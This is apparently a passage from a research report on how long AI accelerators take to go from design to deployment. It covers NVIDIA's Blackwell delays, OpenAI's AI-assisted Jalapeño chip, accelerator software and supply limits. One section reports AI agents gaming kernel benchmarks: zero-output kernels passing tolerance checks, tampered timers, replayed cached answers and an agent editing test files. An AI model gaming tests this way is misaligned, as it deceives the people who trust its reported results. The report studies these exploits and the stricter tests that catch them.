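Air can't easily carry away that much heat from one rack, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips. Removing 100 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 2.4 liters a second. A blocked channel makes a chip overheat, and a leaking joint can ruin the electronics below it. The power supply also has to handle GPUs that start and stop calculating together. If each GPU's power draw changes by 500 watts, the load on the rack changes by 36 kilowatts within milliseconds.

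Small error rates matter more when a rack has thousands of parts. If each of a rack's 5,000 cables has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad connection, about 39% of racks will have at least one.

Some faults are too rare to find in a laboratory. Suppose a fault stops a GPU once every 50,000 hours on average. Engineers testing 20 GPUs would wait more than three months on average to see it. It would occur about once a month in a rack of 72 GPUs, and about once every five hours in a data center with 10,000.

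Engineers can do part of this work before the chips arrive, for example by testing the cooling with electric heaters in place of GPUs. But they need many real chips to test the complete system, so they can't finish until the foundry has made them.

### What went wrong with Blackwell

NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024. Each GPU consists of two large dies, which TSMC joins using CoWoS-L, an advanced packaging method then new to high-volume production. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that Blackwell would start shipping in the second fiscal quarter (Quartz), which ended on July 28.

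In early August, news reports described a Blackwell delay of three months or more because of technical problems, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. Fortune (2024) says the technology site The Information reported a design flaw.

NVIDIA confirmed part of this on August 28. In NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2024), Kress wrote that the company had shipped samples to customers during the second quarter and had changed the GPU mask to improve yield. Production would start ramping up in the fourth fiscal quarter, which began in late October, and bring in several billion dollars of revenue by late January. Huang said no functional changes were necessary and, according to Fierce Sensors, that customers were already receiving functional samples.

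NVIDIA also set aside $908 million that quarter for inventory and excess purchase commitments. In its quarterly report, it attributed this mainly to low-yielding Blackwell material but didn't give Blackwell's exact share. Provisions had been $576 million in the same quarter a year earlier, so the extra cost of the flaw may have been well below $908 million. The new provisions, partly offset by the release of some older ones, lowered NVIDIA's gross margin by 2.7 percentage points.

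In October, Huang said the chip had worked but a design flaw had caused low yield, and that this was "100% NVIDIA's fault" (HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*). He dismissed reports of a quarrel with TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'*, he said TSMC had helped fix the flaw.

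None of these statements explains what the flaw was. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* places it in the processor die and adds that TSMC discovered it late. In August 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis instead pointed to CoWoS-L, a type of package that connects dies through small silicon bridges set in an organic layer. It reported that the materials expanded by different amounts when heated, which could warp the package, and that NVIDIA was redesigning the die's top metal layers and solder bumps.

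Wccftech took Huang's admission to mean that TSMC played no part in the problem. But both accounts could be true, since a die can work electrically and still put too much stress on its package. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* notes that someone asked NVIDIA in August about packaging problems, and Huang's reply about functional changes doesn't rule them out.

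The racks had problems too. The Information reported in November 2024 that 72-GPU racks were overheating and that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to change the design several times. NVIDIA replied that such engineering changes were normal. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that suppliers had solved problems with overheating, coolant leaks, software and connections between chips. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources.

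Sales still grew quickly. NVIDIA reported $11.0 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, more than it had forecast. By its May 2025 earnings call, large cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, according to a summary by VectorShift. That figure makes more sense as a total for all of them, because at roughly $3 million per rack, one company installing that many would spend $39 billion a quarter, and NVIDIA's total quarterly revenue was $44.1 billion. NVIDIA (2025) reported that Blackwell's data-center revenue grew another 17% in the following quarter.

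### The months lost

In May 2024, Huang expected production to ramp up in the third fiscal quarter and customers to have data centers running in the fourth. The ramp began a quarter late, and large numbers of racks came into use around February to May 2025, roughly three to six months later than planned. The estimates in this table are based on those dates.

| Cause | What NVIDIA confirmed | What others reported | Estimated delay |
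|---|---|---|---|
| Mask change | A design flaw lowered yield, and the company changed the mask | A delay of three months or more | 3 months, possibly 6 |
| CoWoS-L packaging | Nothing specific | Uneven expansion and warping | Included in the mask change |
| Racks | Engineering changes, which it called normal | Overheating, leaks and bad connections | 0–3 months more |

Fortune describes shipping in the fourth quarter as the late end of an earlier plan to ship in the second half of the year, and by that looser standard the chips were hardly late.

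A three-month delay would fit a metal-only respin with held wafers, which takes 2–4 months by the earlier estimate. It would also fit the SemiAnalysis report of changes to the top metal layers. A respin with a full mask set would have taken 6–10 months, so NVIDIA probably avoided a longer delay.

Huang's admission suggests that better design work could have prevented the flaw. But NVIDIA spent $3.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2024, so it could have afforded more engineers to check the package. If the packaging account is right, the company more likely lacked data on how a new combination of materials would bend. AI agents could have simulated many more combinations of material properties, and one of those runs might have revealed the danger. If the agents had a one-in-three chance of preventing a three-month delay, the expected saving would be one month.

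More design labor would probably have helped less with the racks. Engineers can simulate coolant flow and improve a joint on a computer, but they have to build and run racks to find a leak that starts after weeks of heating and cooling.

Blackwell was also an unusually large change. Huang said a working Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, all of which had to enter production at the same time. NVIDIA warns in its quarterly report that releasing more complex products more often could cause quality problems and delays, and that customers may not adopt them as fast as it expects.

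### Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

Blackwell Ultra, which followed in 2025, caused much less trouble. In August, NVIDIA said the change was easy for cloud companies because its GB300 racks shared the architecture, software and physical footprint of the GB200. It was producing about 1,000 racks a week. The Financial Times had reported that NVIDIA kept the old circuit-board layout for the GB300 instead of a planned new one because of installation problems. According to S&P Global, NVIDIA raised its inventory from $11 billion to $15 billion in one quarter to help increase production of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra.

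Rubin is a better test because all six of its main chips are new. They had all taped out by late August 2025, when Huang said they were in TSMC's factory (TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*). NVIDIA sent the first Vera Rubin samples to customers in late February 2026, according to UDN's *輝達財報／七大重點整理 宣告Rubin晶片已送樣客戶 下半年量產出貨*. The first quarter with production shipments ended on October 25.

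| | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| First customer samples | May–July 2024 | February 2026 |
| First quarter of production shipments | November 2024–January 2025 | August–October 2026 |
| Revenue in that quarter | $11.0 billion | Nearly $20 billion |
| Share of data-center revenue | 31% | 19% |
| Time for large cloud companies to put racks into production | About two months | About one month |

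The last row comes from NVIDIA's claim that cloud companies put Rubin systems into production twice as fast as Grace Blackwell, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). NVIDIA also called Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history. That is true in dollars, but Blackwell made up a larger share of NVIDIA's data-center sales in its first quarter than Rubin did in its own.

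Design work done years earlier shortened the assembly of Rubin racks, the third generation of their kind. NVIDIA replaced the cables inside the trays with fixed connectors and claims that this makes assembly up to 18 times faster.

The time before production shrank much less. Rubin took at least 11 months to go from tapeout to production shipments, and five to eight of those months came after the first customer samples. Blackwell took three to nine months to go from samples to production, even with a mask change.

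NVIDIA has not announced a comparable mask change for Rubin. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the next quarter as Rubin shipments grow, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Low yield could cause such a fall, but Tom's Hardware attributes it to higher component and manufacturing costs that NVIDIA absorbed to honor existing orders. NVIDIA's gross margin was similarly low early in the Blackwell ramp, at 71.3% excluding a charge for chips it could no longer sell to China.

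Company announcements are a poor guide to exact dates. NVIDIA said in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production, weeks before customers had samples. In August, NVIDIA (2026) described the platform as "ramping into full production", with racks running at five cloud companies.

### What AI can shorten

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes how language models can interpret specifications, write test scenarios and reason about failures before a chip is manufactured. Agents could do similar work during bring-up, such as comparing error logs from hundreds of chips overnight, drafting firmware fixes and writing a short test that triggers a fault. According to the survey, logs and signal records can be too large for a model to process at once, and its reasoning can be wrong. Engineers would therefore have to confirm each diagnosis on the chip.

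Testing a fix can take longer than writing it. Suppose a fault appears once every 50 hours on average. Even if a fix did nothing, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 150 hours, so engineers need at least that much testing to be reasonably sure it worked. An agent that writes the fix in ten minutes doesn't shorten the test, but running it on ten machines at once would cut the wait to 15 hours.

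AI could help engineers choose which chips to stress and spot early signs of wear, but the 1,000-hour test would still take 1,000 hours. AI also can't replace a leaking joint or produce the thousands of GPUs needed to expose a rare fault.

Suppose half of the four months of bring-up in the 44-month example goes to debugging, firmware and writing tests, and the other half to measurements and stress tests. Making the first half four times faster would save 1.5 months and make the whole project 1.04 times faster. If design already took no time, the same saving would cut the project from 20 months to 18.5 and make it 1.08 times faster.

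## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, from first design to deployment

Jalapeño is an inference accelerator that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom, using its own AI models for part of the work. It is the best-documented AI-assisted accelerator so far. Its processor die is about as large as a lithography machine can print and is made on TSMC's N3P node, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that the package also holds 216 GB of HBM4 memory and is rated at 700 watts.

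### What the nine months cover

Sources differ on which stages OpenAI's nine-month claim covers. OpenAI's June announcement (2026) says "from design to production" in its summary and "initial design to manufacturing tape-out" further down. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives the span as concept to tapeout. OpenAI's engineers described the project in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference, and ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports nine months from initial RTL to tapeout. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* give the same endpoints.

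Only the period from first RTL to tapeout fits the other known dates. Shan and colleagues put tapeout in November 2025, so the first RTL dates from about February of that year. This agrees with OpenAI's later post on chip design, which says its engineers began using the o3-mini model on Jalapeño in early 2025. A slide at Hot Chips dated the architecture concept to late 2024. Production came later, if it has started, since OpenAI was still qualifying the chip in August 2026, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

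In September 2026, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, gave Tom's Hardware a conflicting start date: "we started that work, back in November 2025". If the RTL work had begun then, a nine-month project would have taped out in August 2026, three months after the first chips reached the lab. Ho may have given the month of the tapeout by mistake, or he may have meant work on the second version of the chip.

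Shan and colleagues also use "9 months" for the period from the November tapeout to the August benchmark results. The two periods are consecutive, so OpenAI took about 18 months to get from first RTL to published results.

### The dates

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | Nine months before tapeout |
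| November 2025 | Tapeout of the first version, A0 | Shan and colleagues |
| May 2026 | First chips in the lab | Infobae |
| June 24, 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil the chip | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Second version, B0, is in the factory | Shan and colleagues |
| By the end of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | OpenAI |
| By December 1, 2026 | No public report of deployment | News reports |
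| 2027, mostly late in the year | Planned volume production | Shan and colleagues |

Some of these dates could be off by a few months. The November tapeout was for the complete CoWoS package, and the processor die may have gone to TSMC earlier. If the nine months are counted back from that earlier date, the first RTL is older too. The Hot Chips slide also lists OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as running in early 2026, before there were any chips to run it on, so that entry may refer to an emulator.

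The deployment plans have been modest from the start. In June, Broadcom expected commercial use at Microsoft and other partners by the end of the year, while OpenAI expected substantial volume only in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). By August, OpenAI was promising only a limited number of systems in 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026)). In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) described the chips' first use as still planned.

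The latest news is from December 1, when CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in one data center. Reuters could not verify the report. Shan and colleagues estimate that a pair of racks with 128 chips in total draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power at most about 240,000 chips.

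### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI's engineers wrote parts of the design with XLS, an open-source tool that began at Google. Designers describe a circuit in something close to ordinary program code, and XLS converts it into Verilog, a common language for RTL. This approach suited language models, according to Infobae. Engineers asked the models to analyze, change or write parts of the design, then checked the results.

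OpenAI's most specific claims are about arithmetic circuits. It reports that one redesigned multiplier needed about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The team estimates that the models' suggestions reduced the area of standard cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, two of the chip's main arithmetic blocks. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported an 8% reduction for what appears to be the same vector unit, so the two figures may use different measures of area.

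Smaller circuits improve a chip but don't shorten its development. On the schedule, OpenAI says only that AI helped engineers explore implementations and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, without saying how many months this saved. The engineers used the faster cycles to keep improving the design, and ServeTheHome reports major changes up to the day they froze the RTL.

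People and conventional software did much of the rest. Broadcom worked mainly on physical design and manufacturing, and the hardware maker Celestica helped with boards and racks. OpenAI used standard tools for signoff because, in Ho's words, "There's no real alternative today." Infobae reported that even late in the project, OpenAI's most advanced internal models were only close to operating some design tools on their own.

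Once the chips arrived in May, engineers used Codex to write and tune kernels, the optimized routines that AI models call. One attention kernel went from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. Much of that gain was possible because the first version was so slow, but the result suggests that AI can shorten the software work needed to get a new chip running.

### The speed-up at tapeout and at deployment

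Ho puts the old baseline at 18 months to two years. OpenAI took nine months from first RTL to tapeout, so if the baseline covers the same work, the design stage was 2.0 to 2.7 times faster.

The next table shows how the speed-up shrinks as the schedule gets longer. It assumes that OpenAI started hiring in July 2024, that the first systems go into use in December 2026, and that volume production begins in November 2027. It also assumes that slower design would have added 9–15 months before tapeout and left every other stage unchanged.

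| Period | Jalapeño, months | With the old design time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tapeout | 9 | 18–24 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Hiring to tapeout | 16 | 25–31 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Hiring to first deployment | 29 | 38–44 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Hiring to volume production | 40 | 49–55 | 1.2–1.4 |

If the first deployment slipped to March 2027, the speed-up at that point would still be about 1.3 to 1.5. The speed-up depends more on what Ho's baseline covers. Some published estimates of 18–24 months cover all the work before tapeout, including architecture. If Ho's does too, it should be compared with OpenAI's 16 months from hiring to tapeout, which gives a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.5 at tapeout and 1.1 to 1.3 at first deployment.

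If RTL to tapeout falls from 18 months to nine, the 44-month example takes 35 months, about five fewer than Jalapeño's 40 or so. OpenAI needed roughly one month more than the example before the first RTL and another between tapeout and first silicon. The other three months of the difference come after the first chips arrived, and most of that period is still a forecast. The example therefore seems realistic, if slightly optimistic, about the stages that AI didn't shorten.

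NVIDIA's Rubin reached the same packaging milestone in October 2025, one month before Jalapeño, according to Shan and colleagues. Rubin was shipping in volume by late October 2026, while OpenAI doesn't expect Jalapeño to do so until 2027, so Jalapeño has fallen further behind since tapeout. NVIDIA has far more experience starting production, and AI-assisted design did not make up for that.

### How much of the speed came from AI

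Nobody has designed a comparable chip with the same team and no AI, so it is unknown how much AI contributed to the nine-month schedule. Several other factors could also explain the speed. The team averaged fewer than 100 people but had veterans of Google's TPU program, including Ho. It avoided 3D stacking, which places one working die on top of another, and co-packaged optics, which puts optical connections inside the chip's package. Ho calls such choices "pragmatic trade-offs".

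Broadcom may also have saved time. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic across custom chips. Ho says OpenAI started with no existing code. Both can be true if OpenAI designed the processor from scratch and Broadcom supplied proven circuits for the connections around it.

If this team would have needed 12 months without AI to get from RTL to tapeout, instead of nine, then AI made that work 1.33 times faster. It also brought the first deployment forward from month 32 to month 29, a speed-up of 1.10. If nine months is an industry record, as OpenAI believes, the project is an extreme case, and other companies should expect a smaller speed-up from the same tools.

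AI models have improved since A0 taped out in November 2025, and Ho says the newer ones are enormously better. Models built in 2026 could have worked only on B0 and the software, so a team starting today might get more help than OpenAI did, especially with RTL and debugging.

### Performance and the B0 version

Jalapeño looks competitive, which matters because a fast schedule is worth less if the chip is poor. In OpenAI's tests with three openly available language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. NVIDIA's systems took 1.7 to 3.6 times as long to complete a request. The per-watt comparison uses each chip's rated power, which is 1,200–1,400 watts for NVIDIA's chips.

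OpenAI supplied all of these numbers. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its lab but did not run their full set of benchmarks. The tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are easier to tune for than long sessions with an AI agent. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison than Blackwell because, like Jalapeño, it uses HBM4. They still put Jalapeño ahead of Rubin's July results in output per megawatt, and about level in output per dollar.

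All these results come from A0. B0 should deliver about 25% more performance per watt, which Tom's Hardware considers closer to the gain from a new generation than from a new stepping. It suspects A0 had design oversights but can't say whether people or AI made them. If performance per watt doubles every 24 months, a 25% gain equals almost eight months of progress, nearly as much as the nine months OpenAI saved against the lower end of Ho's baseline. A slower first design might have included some of these improvements, but engineers may have found others only by measuring A0.

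OpenAI has not said which version it will deploy first. B0 wafers were still in the factory in late August, leaving little time to package and qualify the chips before the end of the year, so the first systems may well use A0. If so, the respin would not delay the first deployment, and B0 could still be ready for volume production in 2027.

### Why OpenAI won't tape out a chip every nine months

Ho doubts that OpenAI will run such fast projects back to back. New chips depend on other technologies, which won't be ready that often, and he doesn't want to tape out a chip that is only 2% better than the last because "it's not worth it to change a fleet". He also won't promise nine months for the next design, though he expects it to go faster than it would without AI.

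OpenAI said in August 2026 that its second-generation chip was deep in development, and by the end of September the chip was approaching tapeout. The two generations' tapeouts will therefore be at least ten months apart. OpenAI has not published a release date, but HotHardware mentions reports that the next chip is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. If the chip tapes out around January 2027 and takes 13 months to reach data centers, as planned for Jalapeño, it will arrive in early 2028. That would be about 14 months after the first generation, slightly longer than NVIDIA's one-year interval.

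## Software for new accelerators

A chip that passes every test in bring-up still can't run an AI model until programmers write software for it. Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that describes a model as a series of operators, such as multiplying two matrices or sorting a list. The accelerator's software has to turn each operator into instructions for that chip and divide the work among many chips.

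### The layers between a model and a chip

The table lists the layers from the hardware upward. The last two columns are a rough guide.

| Layer | What it does | Possible before silicon | Needs real chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lets the host computer load programs and manage the chip's memory | Most of the code, on an emulator | Power control, recovery from errors |
| Compiler | Translates a model into the chip's instructions | Nearly all of it | Adjusting its choices to measured speeds |
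| Kernels | Small programs that do the arithmetic | Correct versions | Fast versions |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | Basic functions | Speed and fault recovery across full racks |
| Framework support | Connects PyTorch's operators to the kernels | Most of it | Running large test suites quickly |
| Serving software | Groups users' requests and spreads a model over many chips | Scheduling, on older chips | Long sessions under real load |
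| Debugging tools | Show which step is slow or wrong | Most of the code | Checking the chip's own counters |

Simulators are good enough for writing correct kernels. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, a system in which AI models write kernels for Meta's MTIA accelerators. In a single run on existing MTIA chips, it produced correct kernels for 72.0% of 568 operators. A run with the same AI model on a simulator of an unreleased MTIA chip reached 73.1%. The simulated run also exposed compiler failures and missing features, which the researchers reported to the chip's engineers.

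Fast kernels and software for whole racks take longer. The MI455X is AMD's first accelerator for a 72-GPU rack. In July 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reported that programmers had four models running on a simulator and early chips, but with unstable results. Many fast kernels didn't exist yet, and no layer of the software supported the method that leading AI companies use to spread a large model over many chips. AMD had planned nightly public tests by July but postponed them to October.

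### What immature software looks like to a buyer

Low speed is the first problem a buyer notices. To produce each token for a single user, a server has to read the model's active weights from memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give figures for the model GLM-5. A server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes a second, and the model needs 42 gigabytes per token in an 8-bit format, so the limit is about 1,500 tokens a second. On B300 GPUs, which have the same bandwidth, the best conventional software reached 114 tokens a second, about 7% of the limit. TileRT, a program that keeps the whole model running on the GPU instead of launching thousands of separate kernels, reached 340 on the B200, or 22%. Serving one user at a time is the hardest case for a GPU, but a threefold gain was still possible even over NVIDIA's well-developed software.

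Support for new models may also arrive late. When the Kimi K3 model came out in 2026, AMD's MI355X could run it immediately with short prompts. But in the first week, the chip was unusable for long sessions with vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*. NVIDIA's older Hopper chips were also slow, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes to a lack of tuned kernels.

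The worst faults produce no error message. On AMD's chips, the DeepSeek-R1 model sometimes gave fluent but wrong answers when it served few requests at once, and it scored zero on a mathematics test. Engineers traced the fault to a kernel that used memory without clearing it first, and fixed it in June 2026. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that a related fault remained. The score fell from about 94% to 80% with 64 simultaneous requests but was normal at every other number they tested, so a buyer who tried only 32 and 128 requests would have missed the fault.

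### How the chips compare

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of AI models on different accelerators. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, published the first InferenceX results for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. AMD published its own comparison in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*. The cost figures rely on estimates of what each chip costs to own and run.

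| Chips | Model and conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood and NVIDIA B200 | Qwen3.5, 8-bit, 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 and $0.222 per million tokens | Ibarra and colleagues |
| Ironwood and NVIDIA B200 | Qwen3.5, 8-bit, 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 and 8,903 tokens a second per chip | Ibarra and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X and NVIDIA | Qwen3.5, long coding sessions, 90 tokens a second per user | NVIDIA more than 20 times better | Quilici and colleagues |
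| AMD MI355X and NVIDIA | GLM 5.3, long coding sessions, 150 tokens a second per user | NVIDIA up to 5 times more cost-efficient | Quilici and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X and NVIDIA GB300 rack | Kimi K3, responses in 40–60 seconds | AMD cheaper | Quilici and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X and NVIDIA GB300 rack | DeepSeek R1, 8-bit, high load | AMD cheaper | AMD |

AMD's MI355X ranges from slightly ahead of NVIDIA to 20 times behind. The hardware is the same in every test, so most of that spread probably comes from software. AMD did well on Kimi K3 with ATOM, its own serving program, but Quilici and colleagues say most AI labs avoid ATOM in production because it lacks features they need.

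Ironwood's lead also depends on the number format and on how the model is served. Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic, so NVIDIA stays ahead for customers who accept that format. A GB300 rack that runs prefill and decode on separate machines delivers about 30% more per dollar at moderate response times. Google has separated prefill and decode on its own TPUs for years but had not finished optimizing the technique for outside customers.

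Amazon's Trainium is harder to compare with other chips. SemiAnalysis planned to add TPUs and Trainium to the benchmark within two months of its first release in 2025. The TPU results did not appear until September 2026, and Trainium was not on the August 2026 list of tested chips. The Decoder reports that only NVIDIA submitted results for every new test in MLPerf Inference v6.0, an industry benchmark.

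### Why CUDA keeps its lead

NVIDIA introduced CUDA, the programming platform for its GPUs, in 2006. By NVIDIA's count, CUDA has about six million developers, according to Utro.ru's *ИИ-агенты начали ослаблять программный барьер Nvidia вокруг платформы CUDA* (2026). TechSpot's *A tiny London startup built a CUDA compiler* notes that many applications depend on CUDA's hundreds of specialized libraries. A competitor therefore has to replace those libraries as well as the basic tools.

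Translation programs help only partly. Intel's tool converts about 90% of CUDA code, and programmers must fix the rest by hand, or about 100,000 lines in a million-line program. AMD's tool doesn't fully use some low-level features. The startup Spectral Compute instead compiles CUDA code directly for AMD chips and claims that the result sometimes runs almost six times faster than code from AMD's tool.

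Having many users also helps a chipmaker find bugs in its software. SemiAnalysis says it reports more bugs to AMD than anyone else, which suggests that few outsiders test AMD's software heavily. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's programmers have less than a tenth as much stable GPU capacity for development as NVIDIA's. The volunteers and companies that maintain open-source serving programs also add support for new models on NVIDIA's chips first.

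A company that runs only its own models can skip much of this software work. Meta's MTIA chip can't handle complex numbers, so Hammond and colleagues dropped operators such as Fourier transforms from their list. That suits Meta's recommendation models, but a company that sells chips would lose scientific customers by doing the same. Google has run its own services on TPUs for more than a decade, yet its new PyTorch software for outside customers was still in private testing in September 2026. Two earlier designs were awkward because they had to translate between PyTorch and Google's own tools.

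### Kernels written by AI

In August 2025, AMD researchers tested an AI agent called GEAK on 30 kernels that experts had also written. It got 19 right, and these ran at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions on average. By December, after several runs, TritorX had produced correct kernels for 481 MTIA operators, or 84.7% of the operators on its list. An operator counted only if its kernel passed all of its tests, which totaled more than 20,000 across all operators. On 200 MTIA chips, 95% of a run finished in two hours. Hammond and colleagues measured only whether the TritorX kernels were correct, not how fast they ran.

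Covering 85% of operators isn't enough to run every model. *KernelEvolve* (2025) explains that if a model needs a missing operator, programmers have to rewrite the model or run that step on an ordinary processor. Conventional tools can close part of the gap. In *Triton for MTIA* (2026), Meta's compiler handled 94.5% of the operator cases from ten internal models used for inference, and most of the failures came from hardware limits.

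Anthropic made the boldest claim in November 2026, when it told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had done the software work for running Claude on AMD's MI355X in about three days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. Anthropic said such work used to take dozens of engineers 6–12 months. According to a footnote, the three days covered only prefill for one model "at a useful level of performance". Anthropic has not disclosed how the speed compares with that on NVIDIA's chips.

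AMD was already selling the MI355X with a working driver, compiler and libraries, so the three days measure how quickly AI can move a model to an existing platform. A company with a new chip has to build the platform first. The startup Infinity says its agents built a software layer similar to CUDA for a d-Matrix accelerator in ten hours, which is closer to that case. According to Utro.ru, nobody has independently checked the layer's quality.

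Agents also need chips to test their code on, and TritorX alone used 200. One engineer can run dozens of agents at once, and Shan and colleagues report that AMD doesn't have enough GPUs for them. The shortage would be worse for a new accelerator, because the agents would have to share the small first batch of chips with the bring-up engineers.

### Speed-ups that exploited the test

KernelBench, a common test of AI-written kernels, allows a kernel's output to differ slightly from the correct one, by up to 0.01 for some number formats. If every correct value is smaller than that, a kernel that outputs only zeros will pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two kernels that passed without doing the required work. When the researchers asked a model to speed up 11 working kernels, it achieved no overall gain. It returned one unchanged, although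 that kernel ran 67 times slower than the baseline.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels for such exploits, or 14.5% of those submitted by AI agents. In 259 cases, the kernel calculated in a less precise format than the task required. Another 134 tampered with the timing functions, 100 ran work where the timer didn't record it, and 67 saved the correct answer during the accuracy check and replayed it during the speed test.

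Stricter tests remove most of these cases. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared AI-written kernels with a faster PyTorch baseline and added hidden accuracy tests. Two AI models then inspected the 453 kernels that passed the tests and beat the baseline. The audit confirmed six exploits (1.3%), though the models may have missed others.

AMD's developers had to stop GEAK's agent from editing the test files. They also fixed an error that made GEAK measure the original kernel instead of the new one. With such safeguards in place, one kernel rewrite made a complete workload on the MI355X about 22% faster. Gains on another kind of kernel stalled at about 10%.

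### From working silicon to productive use

Cheap programming labor could remove the software delay sooner than the physical ones, because a new kernel needs no masks or wafers. But engineers still have to check the kernel under realistic conditions. Suppose a company wants to test one model in four number formats, with ten batch sizes, six ways of dividing it among chips, and one optional feature on or off. That makes 480 combinations. If each accuracy test takes an hour on an eight-chip server, the full set takes 20 days on one server or two days on ten. Training is harder to check, since a small numerical error can build up for weeks before anyone notices.

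Regaining customers' trust may take longer than fixing a chip. According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, and skipped AMD's next two products. Microsoft has now agreed to deploy the MI455X.

The ranges below are rough judgments of the time from the first packaged chips that execute programs correctly to regular use on real workloads. They assume the chip needs no respin.

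| Who uses the chip | Months with mostly human labor | Months with current AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A company running a few of its own models | 6–12 | 3–9 |
| Outside customers running many different models | 12–24 | 6–18 |

The 6–12 months match Anthropic's past experience with new accelerators. The lower limit of three months allows for bring-up, which AI can shorten only partly. OpenAI plans about seven months between Jalapeño's first chips and their first deployment, which is within the range for a company with its own models. Outside customers wait longer because the seller has to support models and settings it didn't choose. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that even NVIDIA's software for the B200 was unfinished after shipments began.

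In the 44-month example, 15 months pass between first silicon and the end of the production ramp. A company running its own models could finish the software in that time even without AI, so faster programming would not bring volume deployment forward. If design took no time and the chip needed no respin, only ten months would remain. Software that took 12 months would then delay deployment by two months, and AI agents could remove that delay.

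Better software can also make a chip more useful. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA doubled its throughput in one MLPerf test through software alone. If hardware performance doubles every 24 months, that gain equals two years of hardware progress. NVIDIA also uses AI to write kernels, so its competitors could get much faster software and still remain behind.

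## Foundry, packaging and memory capacity

By October 2026, Samsung had sold all the HBM4 it expected to make in 2027, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). A company that finished an accelerator design that month could tape it out but would have to find memory elsewhere to build it in volume. Cheap design labor affects when a design is ready much more directly than how many chips the company can build.

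### The supply formula

Each accelerator needs good processor dies, room on a packaging line, HBM stacks and a powered place in a data center. The scarcest of these limits the number of accelerators, *N*, that can enter service each month:

*N* = min(*W* × *w*, *K* × *k*, *H*/*h*, *E*/*e*)

Here *W* is the monthly supply of processor wafers, and *w* is the number of accelerators one wafer can supply with dies. *K* is the monthly supply of packaging wafers, and *k* is the number of packages each wafer yields. *H* is the supply of HBM stacks, and *h* is the number in each accelerator. *E* is the data-center power that becomes available each month, and *e* is the power one accelerator uses, including its share of cooling. The computing capacity added each month is *N* × *P*, where *P* is the performance of one accelerator.

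The next table gives an illustrative case. Each accelerator has two of the large dies from the earlier yield example, where a wafer produced 52 good dies.

| Input | Monthly supply | Use | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
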